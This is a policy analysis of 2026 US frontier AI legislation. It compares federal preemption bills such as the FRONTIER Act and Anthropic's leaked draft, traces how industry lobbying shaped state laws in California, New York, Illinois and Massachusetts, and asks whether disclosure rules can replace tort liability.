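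The White House also spoke in favor of liability, but as a way to avoid new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks thought existing liability law would work better than new regulation. Trump added that the Justice Department should step in if models got out of hand. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law might not be strong enough, since courts have few precedents on how careful developers must be or how to divide blame between developers and users. This is a serious weakness in the administration's position, because it relies on lawsuits to keep developers careful while opposing the kind of legislation that could specify when those lawsuits should succeed.

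Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. They are preparing bills on independent testing of advanced models and on consumer protection, and may also clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. The report named no specific bill. The AI LEAD Act and the Hawley–Murphy bill will expire with the current Congress in early January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Trump could veto whatever passes, but he might be most likely to sign a bill that covers only outsiders harmed by AI agents, since Hawley has already supported the idea and the administration says it prefers liability to regulation.

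## Federal bills that would override state laws

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on catastrophic AI risk, and Congress could override all three. In 2026, legislators and companies drafted several federal proposals that would give frontier developers national safety duties and, in exchange, stop states from imposing their own. OpenAI and Anthropic both support this kind of exchange but disagree about its terms.

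### The patchwork argument

Supporters of a single federal law argue that companies cannot build AI under fifty different sets of rules. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned that the country could fall behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Trade associations have used this argument against most of the state bills, and OpenAI has made it twice to California officials.

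The argument is stronger for AI models than for many products. A developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars training one model, which it then releases everywhere. If two states required incompatible safeguards, the developer would have to build a second version or leave one of the states. More likely, it would follow the strictest state's rules across the country, including in states whose voters had no say in them.

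So far, only three states have such laws, and their rules rarely conflict. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes their transparency provisions as substantially identical. A company that reports every incident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline. The worst duplication would occur if Massachusetts required an audit in addition to the one Illinois requires.

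Bullock, of LawAI, makes a better case for federal law by arguing that states lack the capacity to enforce demanding rules. Illinois requires audits but gave no agency explicit power to set standards for auditors. He expects auditors there to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. In California, Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework with only a cursory description of its precautions, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. The US Commerce Department has decades of experience writing detailed technical rules and could set minimum standards for both auditors and frameworks.

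Opponents reply that Congress would remove state rules without replacing them. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said that a bipartisan House draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and trades away state protections "for nothing in return", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. This criticism is wrong about catastrophic risk, because the draft contained federal duties stricter than any state's. It is closer to the truth on child safety, where the draft could have overridden some state laws and had no rules of its own.

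### From the 2025 moratorium to the 2026 texts

Haworth's complaint applies much better to an earlier proposal. In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee tried to use the budget bill to stop states for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". The clause, quoted in IAPP's *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*, would have covered far more than frontier models. Bullock writes that it would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing". The budget law President Trump signed that July did not include the clause.

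Trump tried again on December 11, 2025, with an executive order that left preemption itself to Congress. It directed the White House science office to recommend legislation preempting state laws that conflicted with the administration's AI policy (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*).

The administration's attitude to federal safety rules changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from a related Anthropic model, Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock thought the legal authority for the ban was questionable and noted that Anthropic got no due process. The episode gave developers their own reason to want a statute, because a clear law giving the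 government power over their models could also limit that power.

Four texts would do both to some degree. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. On July 23 they introduced a revised version of the draft's frontier rules as the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Senate negotiators were working on a third text in September. On October 16, Politico published the fourth, a confidential draft that Anthropic had been showing to legislators.

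| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Senate negotiators' draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Licensed auditors | Yearly audits, plus licensed assessors for the largest companies | In dispute | Registered evaluators without licenses |
| Who could stop a release | Nobody has a specific power to | Secretary of Commerce | The federal government | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
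| On what proof | Not applicable | Imminent catastrophic risk | Not settled | Foreseeable, imminent risk from one of three sources |
| State laws overridden | Laws on developing models, for three years | Laws on disclosure, outside checks and incident reports, with no end date | Scope not public | Laws on the same three subjects, and state orders suspending models |
| Ordinary tort suits | Survive | Almost certainly survive | Unknown | Unclear |

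### What developers would have to do

The draft Great American AI Act built on the state laws. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, developers would have to publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new model and report incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in revenue would also have to hire a licensed auditor to judge whether their precautions were adequate and whether they had kept their promises. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation, while the states cap the total at between $1 million and $3 million, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

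The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps those fines and sorts developers into three tiers. Developers that train a model above the usual computing threshold must publish reports on new models and report incidents within 72 hours. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a framework, follow it and pay for a yearly compliance audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must hire a licensed assessor, which reports at least every six months. A startup with no revenue would be exempt from the requirements of the top two tiers, however much it spent.

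The assessor judges whether a company's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a standard that the state laws lack. If the assessor recommends changes, the company has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the assessor then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill itself does not require the changes, though federal regulators would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. An assessor can lose its license if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, so it has a reason to be strict with the company that hires it.

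The bill would also close the gap in incident reporting that the Hugging Face hack exposed. Developers would have to report any "loss of control" of a model and any unauthorized access to its weights, even if no one was hurt. The bill does not define "loss of control", but the July break-in should qualify. Unlike SB 53, the bill has no whistleblower protections. The June draft protected employees who reported violations of federal AI law, a provision Bullock thought added little to existing state protections.

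Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that returned to the idea at the center of SB 1047. Their draft would create a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cites a Reuters report. The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. They were also divided over how far to go, Gold (2026) reported on September 11 in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*.

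Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine a company and its models. The company could pay the evaluators if the fee did not depend on the results. The draft also has rules on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research.

### Who could stop a release

The June draft let federal and state attorneys general ask a court to stop violations, but the official summary lists no power to block a model because it is dangerous. Bullock complained that it was unclear what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate.

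The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be foreseeable and material, and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which can last 45 days and needs only a preliminary determination. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, where the Secretary must show "adequate evidence". A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding.

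Judges could suspend a provisional order only on constitutional grounds, and could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. A company that disobeyed an order could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years. In return, no federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. An administration that wanted to repeat the Fable order for that reason would have to follow this procedure.

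The Secretary could use this power only after learning of the danger. In the earlier hospital example, a licensed assessor who learned of the worm before release would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours. But a company that spent $400 million training a model might fall well below the top tier, and would then have no assessor.

The Senate draft would also have let the government block a model and the company challenge the decision in court afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would first have to petition a federal court and prove its case, so a dangerous model would normally stay available until a judge ruled. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

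Commerce would also have fewer grounds to act. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The harm thresholds match those in California's law, but the list of risks omits chemical weapons. If a company's filter against chemical-weapons requests failed, as in the Chicago gas attack example, Commerce apparently could not use this power to have the model withdrawn. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

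### Which state laws would fall

The Great American AI Act draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It probably would not have spared the three new state frontier AI laws, although the Washington Examiner reported that it would. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the wording could reach all three, and Bullock agrees.

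Bullock expected courts to look at what a state law does instead of how legislators describe it. He cited *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court held that California's ban on selling certain meat was in effect a command to slaughterhouses, which federal law already regulated. By the same logic, a state law on how companies may offer chatbots to children could be overridden if companies could comply only by training their models differently. He thought Texas's AI law and Colorado's new law on automated decisions would almost certainly be overridden. But he worried most about laws that states had not yet written, because the three-year ban would have prevented states from responding to more capable models.

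The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" for disclosure, outside checks and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, though the word "new" might let California argue that SB 53's existing duties survive. The clause would also block the Massachusetts audits and evaluations.

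The bill's savings clause lists state powers that the bill leaves alone, including rules for the businesses and people who use AI and "the protection of minors from harms arising from the use of AI systems". Some other state rules would remain in force because they fall outside the three areas. California could apparently keep the whistleblower protections in SB 53. California and New York abandoned a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, but a state could still revive it, because the bill's limits on stopping a model apply only to federal officials.

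Anthropic's draft would prevent that. It would override state laws in the same three areas. Hashim reports that it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would leave child-safety and civil-rights laws in place.

Nothing in the FRONTIER Act delays its override of state laws, so SB 53's framework duty could end on the day the bill became law. Developers would then have up to a year to publish a federal framework. The bill also has no clause restoring state laws if a court strikes down the federal disclosure duties. NetChoice has argued that similar duties in the RAISE Act might violate the First Amendment.

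### Whether victims could still sue

According to its official summary, the June draft would not have overridden "laws of general applicability, common law remedies, or laws regulating AI use or deployment", so someone injured by a carelessly released model could still have sued for negligence. A state statute that made AI developers strictly liable, like the one proposed in Rhode Island, would have been more likely to be overridden, because it is not part of the common law and applies only to AI. A court might have treated it as a law regulating AI development rather than use or deployment.

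The FRONTIER Act does not mention tort or common law. Its savings clause protects "generally applicable laws, regulations, orders, or other requirements that do not target" AI developers. Negligence law fits that description because it applies to everyone. Even without the clause, most injury suits would fall outside the areas the bill overrides, since they would concern a developer's carelessness, not its disclosures or audits. For the same reason, a strict liability statute like Rhode Island's would probably be safer under this bill than under the June draft.

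The bill would make a licensed assessor "immune from suit and liability under Federal and State law" for losses from a catastrophe involving a model it assessed. The only exception is for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Developers would get no such protection, another sign that the bill's sponsors meant to leave developers' liability alone. The immunity may help create a market for assessors, who could hardly insure against a $1 billion judgment, but victims could recover nothing from an assessor that was merely careless.

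Some doubt remains about whether lawsuits over missing warnings would survive. A plaintiff might argue that a careful developer would have warned the public of a known danger, and the developer could reply that federal law now governs disclosure of catastrophic risk. The Supreme Court accepted a comparable argument in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), reading the word "requirement" in a law on medical devices to include duties under state tort law. The savings clause is a good answer to this argument, but naming "common law remedies", as the June draft did, would be a simple way to remove the doubt.

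The Senate negotiators had not published their draft, so nobody outside the talks could know how it would affect lawsuits. A federal duty of care could help victims if they could cite a breach of it in court, or hurt them if Congress made federal enforcement the only remedy. Hashim's account of Anthropic's draft does not mention damages suits. A clause that stops state courts from suspending a model would not necessarily stop them from awarding damages to people the model has injured, but only an explicit savings clause would settle this. Trahan's separate CLAIM Act draft would make some suits easier, so at least one sponsor of the FRONTIER Act wants both federal safety rules and more liability.

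### OpenAI's and Anthropic's routes to a federal law

OpenAI published its own plan on June 2, two days before the Great American AI Act draft. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, reproduces the text. Under the strategy, which OpenAI called "reverse federalism," states first develop similar laws, and Congress then adopts the common version nationally and overrides the states. A state that departs from the common version leaves Congress with less of a consensus to adopt, which helps explain why OpenAI welcomed New York's alignment with California and endorsed the Illinois audits but resisted when Massachusetts legislators went further.

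The plan would require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models before release, once the center had enough staff. Its job would be "not to approve or block deployments", and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that the rule would bind companies least when the center was most overloaded. A time-limited extension would be a safer default.

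OpenAI also wrote that liability frameworks "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility". A few weeks earlier, it had disavowed the shield in Illinois's SB 3444, but that statement concerned only one bill. The newer statement is broader, though the word "blanket" leaves room for partial shields. Khan calls it a stance rather than a standard because it does not say who could sue, how careful a developer must be, or whether following the federal rules would be a full defense or only evidence of care.

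Khan's main warning is that if Congress overrides state laws first, they would end years before all the federal rules could work. Congress can override state laws immediately, but there are few independent auditors, and methods for measuring some of the risks, such as loss of control, do not yet exist.

Anthropic supported disclosure in California, then yearly audits in Illinois, then regular model evaluations in Massachusetts. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company told Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Each stronger state law raises the standard a federal replacement has to meet and gives other companies more reason to want one. Whether or not Anthropic intended this, its approach works against OpenAI's, which needs the states to adopt the same version of the law.

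Anthropic's leaked federal draft was surprising given its earlier positions. In July, Anthropic had welcomed a Massachusetts bill under which the attorney general would set standards for evaluators. The draft would override any such law and let evaluators certify themselves. Anthropic had also said in 2025 that regulators should be able to update SB 53's rules, but Hashim found that the draft never lets Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

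### The reaction to Anthropic's draft

An Anthropic spokesperson said that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", which the company had promoted since June. The bill appears to match that framework only in part. Khan describes the framework as a testing system modeled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The draft kept the outside evaluations but required Commerce to prove an imminent catastrophe to a judge.

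The Fable order may explain the change. Anthropic published its framework on June 10, and Commerce forced it to withdraw the model two days later. Hashim saw the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself after a "capricious executive branch" had targeted it. Anthropic was already wary in 2024, when it objected to letting California's attorney general seek court orders before any harm had occurred.

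Bullock criticized the lack of licensing, predicting that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price". He had said much the same about Illinois. The criticism is more serious here because a weak federal law, unlike a weak Illinois one, would prevent states from passing stronger laws.

Nathan Calvin of Encode said that the draft made him "viscerally angry". A judge deciding whether to block a model would have to weigh the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not mention the harm of leaving the model available. This omission gives the judge grounds to refuse an order even after Commerce has proved the required risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, though a judge would hardly ignore such a risk. Calvin also argued that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court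 order against a frontier model than it is under existing law. That follows from the draft's ban on state orders and on action by any other federal agency.

Hashim thought the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and too rigid. It would override state laws and leave Commerce unable to set standards, so only Congress could strengthen the rules, while Anthropic's own co-founder Jack Clark thought AI might be able to improve itself without human help within a year. Hashim thought the draft had good provisions on company security and dealt better than the FRONTIER Act with models that escape containment and the automation of AI research. But he did not think these strengths made up for the weaker evaluators and the obstacles to blocking a model.

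Within days, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested future proposals would deal with some of the other problems. He did not promise to license evaluators or to let Commerce act without a court.

Any revised version will probably go to the next Congress. The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Like the Senate's liability bills, it will expire with this Congress unless it passes first. Trahan's fellow Democrats may want a stronger bill than hers, since their House commission on AI said that the June draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

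## How far lobbying changed the texts

The frontier AI bills in California and New York grew weaker before they became law, while the Massachusetts proposal grew stronger. In the table below, an arrow separates a bill's early text from its latest text, and an entry without an arrow applies to both unless it gives a date.

| Bill | Duty of care or release ban | Maximum penalty | Who may sue under it | Outside audits | Incident deadline | Existing tort claims |
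|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (June → August 2024, vetoed) | Ban plus "reasonable assurance" → ban plus "reasonable care" | 10% of development costs, 30% for repeats → same shares of computing costs | Attorney general | From 2028 → yearly from 2026 | 72 hours | Unchanged |
| California SB 53 (July → September 2025, signed) | Neither | $10 million → $1 million | Attorney general | Yearly from 2030 → none | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Unchanged |
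| New York RAISE Act (2025 → March 2026, enacted) | Ban → neither | $10 million, $30 million for repeats → $1 million, $3 million for repeats | Attorney general | Yearly in the March 2025 draft → none | 72 hours → 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | Unchanged |
| Illinois SB 3444 (February 2026, stalled) | Neither | None | Nobody | None | None | Blocked for the largest harms, unless intentional or reckless |
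| Illinois SB 315 (signed July 2026) | Neither | $1 million, $3 million for repeats | Attorney general | Yearly | Probably 72 hours | No known change |
| Massachusetts (2025 bill → July 2026 Senate text, pending) | Neither | $1 million in the 2025 bill | Attorney general | None → yearly audits and regular model evaluations | 15 days in the 2025 bill | No known change |
| Rhode Island (H 5224, 2025 → H 8052, 2026, both failed) | Strict liability | None | Injured non-users → anyone injured | None | None | Unchanged → two new defenses for developers |

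Sources differ on the deadline in Illinois's SB 315. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives 72 hours, and CSIS gives 15 days. The 72-hour figure is more likely because it matches New York's deadline, and the bill's penalties also match New York's.

None of the California or New York texts let victims sue over a breach of its safety duties, so companies had no such right to lobby against. The closest provision was one on damages in the June 2024 version of SB 1047. It was gone by August, though Anthropic had not asked for its removal.

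The companies' positions, with their dates, were as follows.

| Bill | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Trade associations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Opposed, August 2024 | Support if amended, July 2024; cautiously favorable, August 2024 | Critical letter, 2024 | Opposed, June 2024 | California Chamber, TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed, June 2024 |
| SB 53 | Proposed another route to compliance, August 2025; asked for stronger rules, August 2026 | Endorsed, September 2025 | None listed, September 2025 | None listed, September 2025 | Chamber of Progress opposed, July 2025; California Chamber, TechNet and CCIA opposed unless amended, September 2025 |
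| RAISE Act | None known, June 2025; welcomed the final deal, December 2025 | Critical, June 2025; welcomed the final deal, December 2025 | None known | None known | Eight groups opposed, May 2025; Tech:NYC praised the final deal, December 2025 |
| SB 3444 | Supported, April 2026; disavowed the shield, May 2026 | Opposed, April 2026 | None known | None known | TechNet warned of a patchwork, April 2026 |
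| SB 315 | Supported, May 2026 | Supported, 2026 | None known | None known | None known |
| Massachusetts | Suggested Illinois-style audits, August 2026 | Supported, July 2026 | Objected to evaluations, 2026 | None known | CCIA and the Software and Information Industry Association opposed, July 2026 |
| Rhode Island | None known | None known | None known | None known | TechNet opposed, 2025 and 2026 |

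A company with no recorded position on a bill may still have lobbied on it. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, had concentrated their New York spending on bills like the RAISE Act. Official lists of supporters and opponents are also unreliable. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) quoted the Chamber of Progress at length against SB 53 but did not list the group as an opponent. Its lists, dated September 9, also omitted Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill the day before.

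### Written requests followed by matching text

When a dated letter asks for particular wording and the next draft contains that wording, the letter is good evidence of influence. On July 23, 2024, Anthropic asked for SB 1047 to make the quality of a company's safety framework a factor in judging reasonable care, and the August 15 amendments did so. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) reported the next day that lawmakers had accepted changes proposed by Anthropic "and others".

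Other influences make it harder to credit Anthropic with the rest of the amendments. Calvin, whose organization sponsored the bill, wrote that both startups and larger companies had complained about the uniform pricing rule. He presented a $10 million threshold for modified models, a figure Anthropic had also proposed, as protection for open-source developers. Cost is another explanation for the removal of the Frontier Model Division. Anthropic had addressed its letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills will cost the state and so had its own reason to avoid creating an agency.

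Changes to New York's RAISE Act also partly matched industry objections. In May 2025 eight industry groups objected to the bill's audits and to its penalties based on computing costs, and the legislature removed both before the June votes. It kept the release ban, although the groups had also objected to holding developers responsible for other people's misuse.

OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom brought it at most SB 53's clause on federal incident reporting.

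Some matches are probably coincidences. SB 53 has the 15-day deadline for incident reports that Anthropic had requested in 2024. But the European Union's code of practice, which experts were drafting in the same period, also allows 15 days for some incidents, according to CSIS. Rhode Island's 2026 bill dropped the threshold that TechNet had called arbitrary, but this exposed far more companies to lawsuits, which TechNet surely did not want.

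### Cuts that coincided with lobbying

California legislators cut provisions from SB 53, including its audits, under heavy lobbying in September 2025. The San Francisco Public Press reported that industry lobbyists had told Wiener they disliked earlier drafts, and cited a Rolling Stone account of tech representatives descending on the Capitol in the final weeks. An Assembly committee wrote that the amendments addressed "opposition concerns". This nearly establishes that lobbying shaped the amendments as a whole, but not which opponent won which cut.

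Outsiders cannot easily find out how much lobbying changed the bills. Wiener did not respond to the newspaper's request for records of his contacts with industry, and legislative officials declined to release them. California's open-records law for the legislature exempts lawmakers' correspondence.

New York dropped the release ban from its bill and cut the penalties by 90 per cent during an equally intense lobbying campaign. Gounardes told the newspaper that the sponsors "felt a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community" as they negotiated with Hochul. The newspaper also cites a New York Times story reporting that Hochul raised money in San Francisco with help from Ron Conway, an investor who backs the super PAC Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC.

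Hochul may also have wanted the same rules as California for her own reasons. Gounardes confirmed that her office insisted on California's approach, and her first proposal went further than Tech:NYC had wanted. The fundraising is therefore weak evidence of what shaped any particular clause.

But California's text was partly a product of lobbying. New York adopted the narrower rule on reporting incidents by copying just 12 lines from SB 53. It also replaced its original test of computing costs with California's narrower $500 million revenue test, as Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains. A company that had won a concession in California could therefore get it in New York without asking again.

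Newsom's veto of SB 1047 also followed opposition from OpenAI, Meta and Google, but Democrats on the House Science Committee had also sent him "serious concerns" on August 15. His stated objection, that the bill covered models based on their size, was not the companies' main complaint.

### Changes with another good explanation

California's move from a duty of care to disclosure is the largest change in the series, and it can be explained without lobbying. Newsom vetoed the stricter bill and appointed experts, who recommended transparency, and Wiener based the next bill on their report. The companies may have influenced Newsom, but Wiener would have had good reason to follow the report even if the companies had not lobbied. The report does not explain why the audits were dropped, though, because the experts favored outside evaluation.

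Cost probably explains part of another change. The July 2025 text of SB 53 sent incident reports to the attorney general, while the September text sent them to the Office of Emergency Services, which already housed the state's cybersecurity center. According to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the state Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year for its duties under the bill, and said it could not absorb the cost. The change would have saved only part of that money, because the attorney general still had to enforce the law.

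The revenue test in SB 53 came from California Assembly committee staff, who proposed a $100 million threshold in July 2025 to spare smaller startups. OpenAI asked Newsom to exempt them almost a month later. The threshold rose to $500 million with the September cuts, but the increase did little for Google or Meta, whose revenues are far above either figure.

New York legislators may have dropped the clause on distilled models for a technical reason. CSIS suggests they realized that a developer could avoid the clause by building a small, dangerous model without distillation.

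CSIS also offers a broader explanation for why the laws resemble what companies already do. It compared nine frameworks, including six state bills, the European code and a proposal from Anthropic, and concluded that they had evolved together. The same few companies, academics and advocacy groups took part in most of them. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, for example, co-wrote the California experts' report and was vice chair of a group working on the European code. This plausibly explains why safety frameworks appear so widely, but it does much less to explain why a particular clause was removed in a particular week, and CSIS itself describes audit requirements as fragile when industry opposes them.

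### What the companies spent

State disclosures show that the companies that said the most in public about these bills did not spend the most on lobbying. The figures below, from CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026), cover lobbying of California officials.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Not given | At least $4.6 million |
| Google | $10 million | More than $3.5 million |
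| Anthropic | None reported | More than $200,000 |
| OpenAI | Nearly $140,000 | More than $155,000 |

Meta and Google together spent roughly 23 times as much on lobbying California in 2025 as Anthropic and OpenAI did. Meta's total was its highest since it began lobbying the state in 2010, but neither Meta nor Google appeared on the official lists for SB 53.

These totals cannot be divided among bills. Google's $10 million in 2024 went towards fighting both AI regulation and a bill to fund journalism. The San Francisco Public Press wrote that Anthropic spent $200,000 to influence SB 53, but CalMatters gives about the same figure for all of Anthropic's state lobbying that year. It is also hard to tell from a payment what the payer got in return. Google gave $10,000 to a nonprofit at Wiener's request in June 2025, and a month later Wiener turned SB 53 from a modest bill into one that regulated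 Google.

Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). The legislature had passed the RAISE Act the month before, so any registered lobbying Anthropic did on the bill came while Governor Hochul was deciding what to do with it. Filings can also show how groups lobby. Transformer found that one firm's contract with the investor-backed American Innovators Network promised "hyperlocal activation services", including recruiting people to "champion responsible AI" and organizing online petitions. Some of what looked like local opinion was therefore the work of a paid firm.

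Federal lobbying spending is much larger. Anthropic spent $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1.02 million, up from $560,000, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic spent nearly eight times as much on federal lobbying in that quarter as it had on California lobbying in the whole previous year. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that the company spent nearly $2 million more in the second quarter, on subjects including AI safety standards.

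### Studies of corporate influence

Researchers have studied the industry's influence on AI legislation, but mostly in Washington and without tracing changes to bills. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, looking for recurring ideas about AI. It draws on the theorist Steven Lukes's argument that power can work by shaping what people believe their interests to be. Such influence would not show up in a request letter, because a legislator who already shares a company's view of the technology needs no persuading.

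The method can identify such ideas, but it cannot show that they changed a vote or a clause. The author also looked specifically for views dominated by industry or by familiar visions of technological progress, so readers cannot tell from the hearings how often legislators rejected those views when writing a bill.

*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the advocacy group Public Citizen, found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work on AI issues. This count indicates the scale of the activity, but it doesn't separate lobbyists who want more regulation from those who want less, or measure whether either group succeeds.

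Comparing a company's requests with successive drafts of a bill, as with Anthropic's 2024 letter, gives better evidence of how far lobbying changed the text. The comparison leaves out private conversations and cannot show what legislators would have done without the letter. It also works only for companies whose written requests are public.

News reports suggest that some companies now prefer drafting bills to opposing them. In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that tech companies were trying to write state chatbot rules that would exempt some of their key products. Those are different bills, but a company that supplies the first draft may never need to request an amendment, and comparing drafts would then show no influence.

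### Where developers lost or disagreed

Industry pressure did not always remove audits. Illinois enacted an audit clause ten months after California dropped its own in September 2025. Both the bill that reached Governor Pritzker and the law he signed included the audits and the $3 million penalty for repeat violations, so he does not seem to have bargained them away the way Hochul did with New York's release ban.

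OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, so it shows that legislators can require audits when leading developers accept them, but it is weaker evidence that legislators act independently of the industry. Massachusetts is a harder test because its Senate approved model evaluations that OpenAI and Google did not want. Legislators there had not agreed on a final text by early December 2026.

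SB 3444, which OpenAI had reportedly initiated, is the best example of a developer failing to get its way. It stalled, and OpenAI disavowed the bill's liability shield. But Anthropic had worked privately against the bill, so one developer's lobbying may have defeated another's. The bill's failure is therefore poor evidence that lobbying does not work.

The legislatures of California and New York also resisted the industry for longer than the final laws suggest. Despite objections from trade associations, both passed bans on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, but each state's governor stopped the ban. A company that loses in the legislature then has only the governor to persuade. In New York, that stage is also the hardest to study, because the governor and sponsors negotiate chapter amendments in private.

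## Whether disclosure can take the place of liability

The disclosure laws in California and New York left tort law in force. Illinois's SB 3444 would have exempted developers from liability for the largest harms they negligently caused if they had published a safety plan. That exchange makes sense only if a duty to publish gives developers about as much reason to be careful as the threat of lawsuits does.

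Economists usually approach such questions through the work of Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a law journal published in 1984, compared lawsuits after an accident with rules that tell people in advance how careful to be. Four things determine which works better:

- whether the company or the state knows more about the risk
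- whether the company could pay for the harm in full
- whether anyone would sue it
- how much each system costs to run

Shavell thought existing law broadly followed this logic, leaving typical accidents mainly to the courts and directly regulating activities that seriously threaten health or the environment.

Disclosure laws differ from both methods Shavell compared, liability and safety regulation. SB 53 does not require developers to compensate victims or meet a set level of care. But it can affect how well both methods work, because it gives regulators, insurers and plaintiffs information that only the developer would otherwise have.

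### Applying the comparison to frontier developers

Developers know their own models far better than a state attorney general does, which is a reason to favor liability. A company that expects to pay for accidents can choose its own precautions, while a regulator who cannot see how risky each company is has to set one standard for all of them. In Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), the best uniform standard suits the average company, so safer companies spend too much on care and riskier ones too little. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) similarly argued to Newsom's working group, in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, that nobody had yet settled which precautions work for AI and that liability lets the people closest to the technology look for them.

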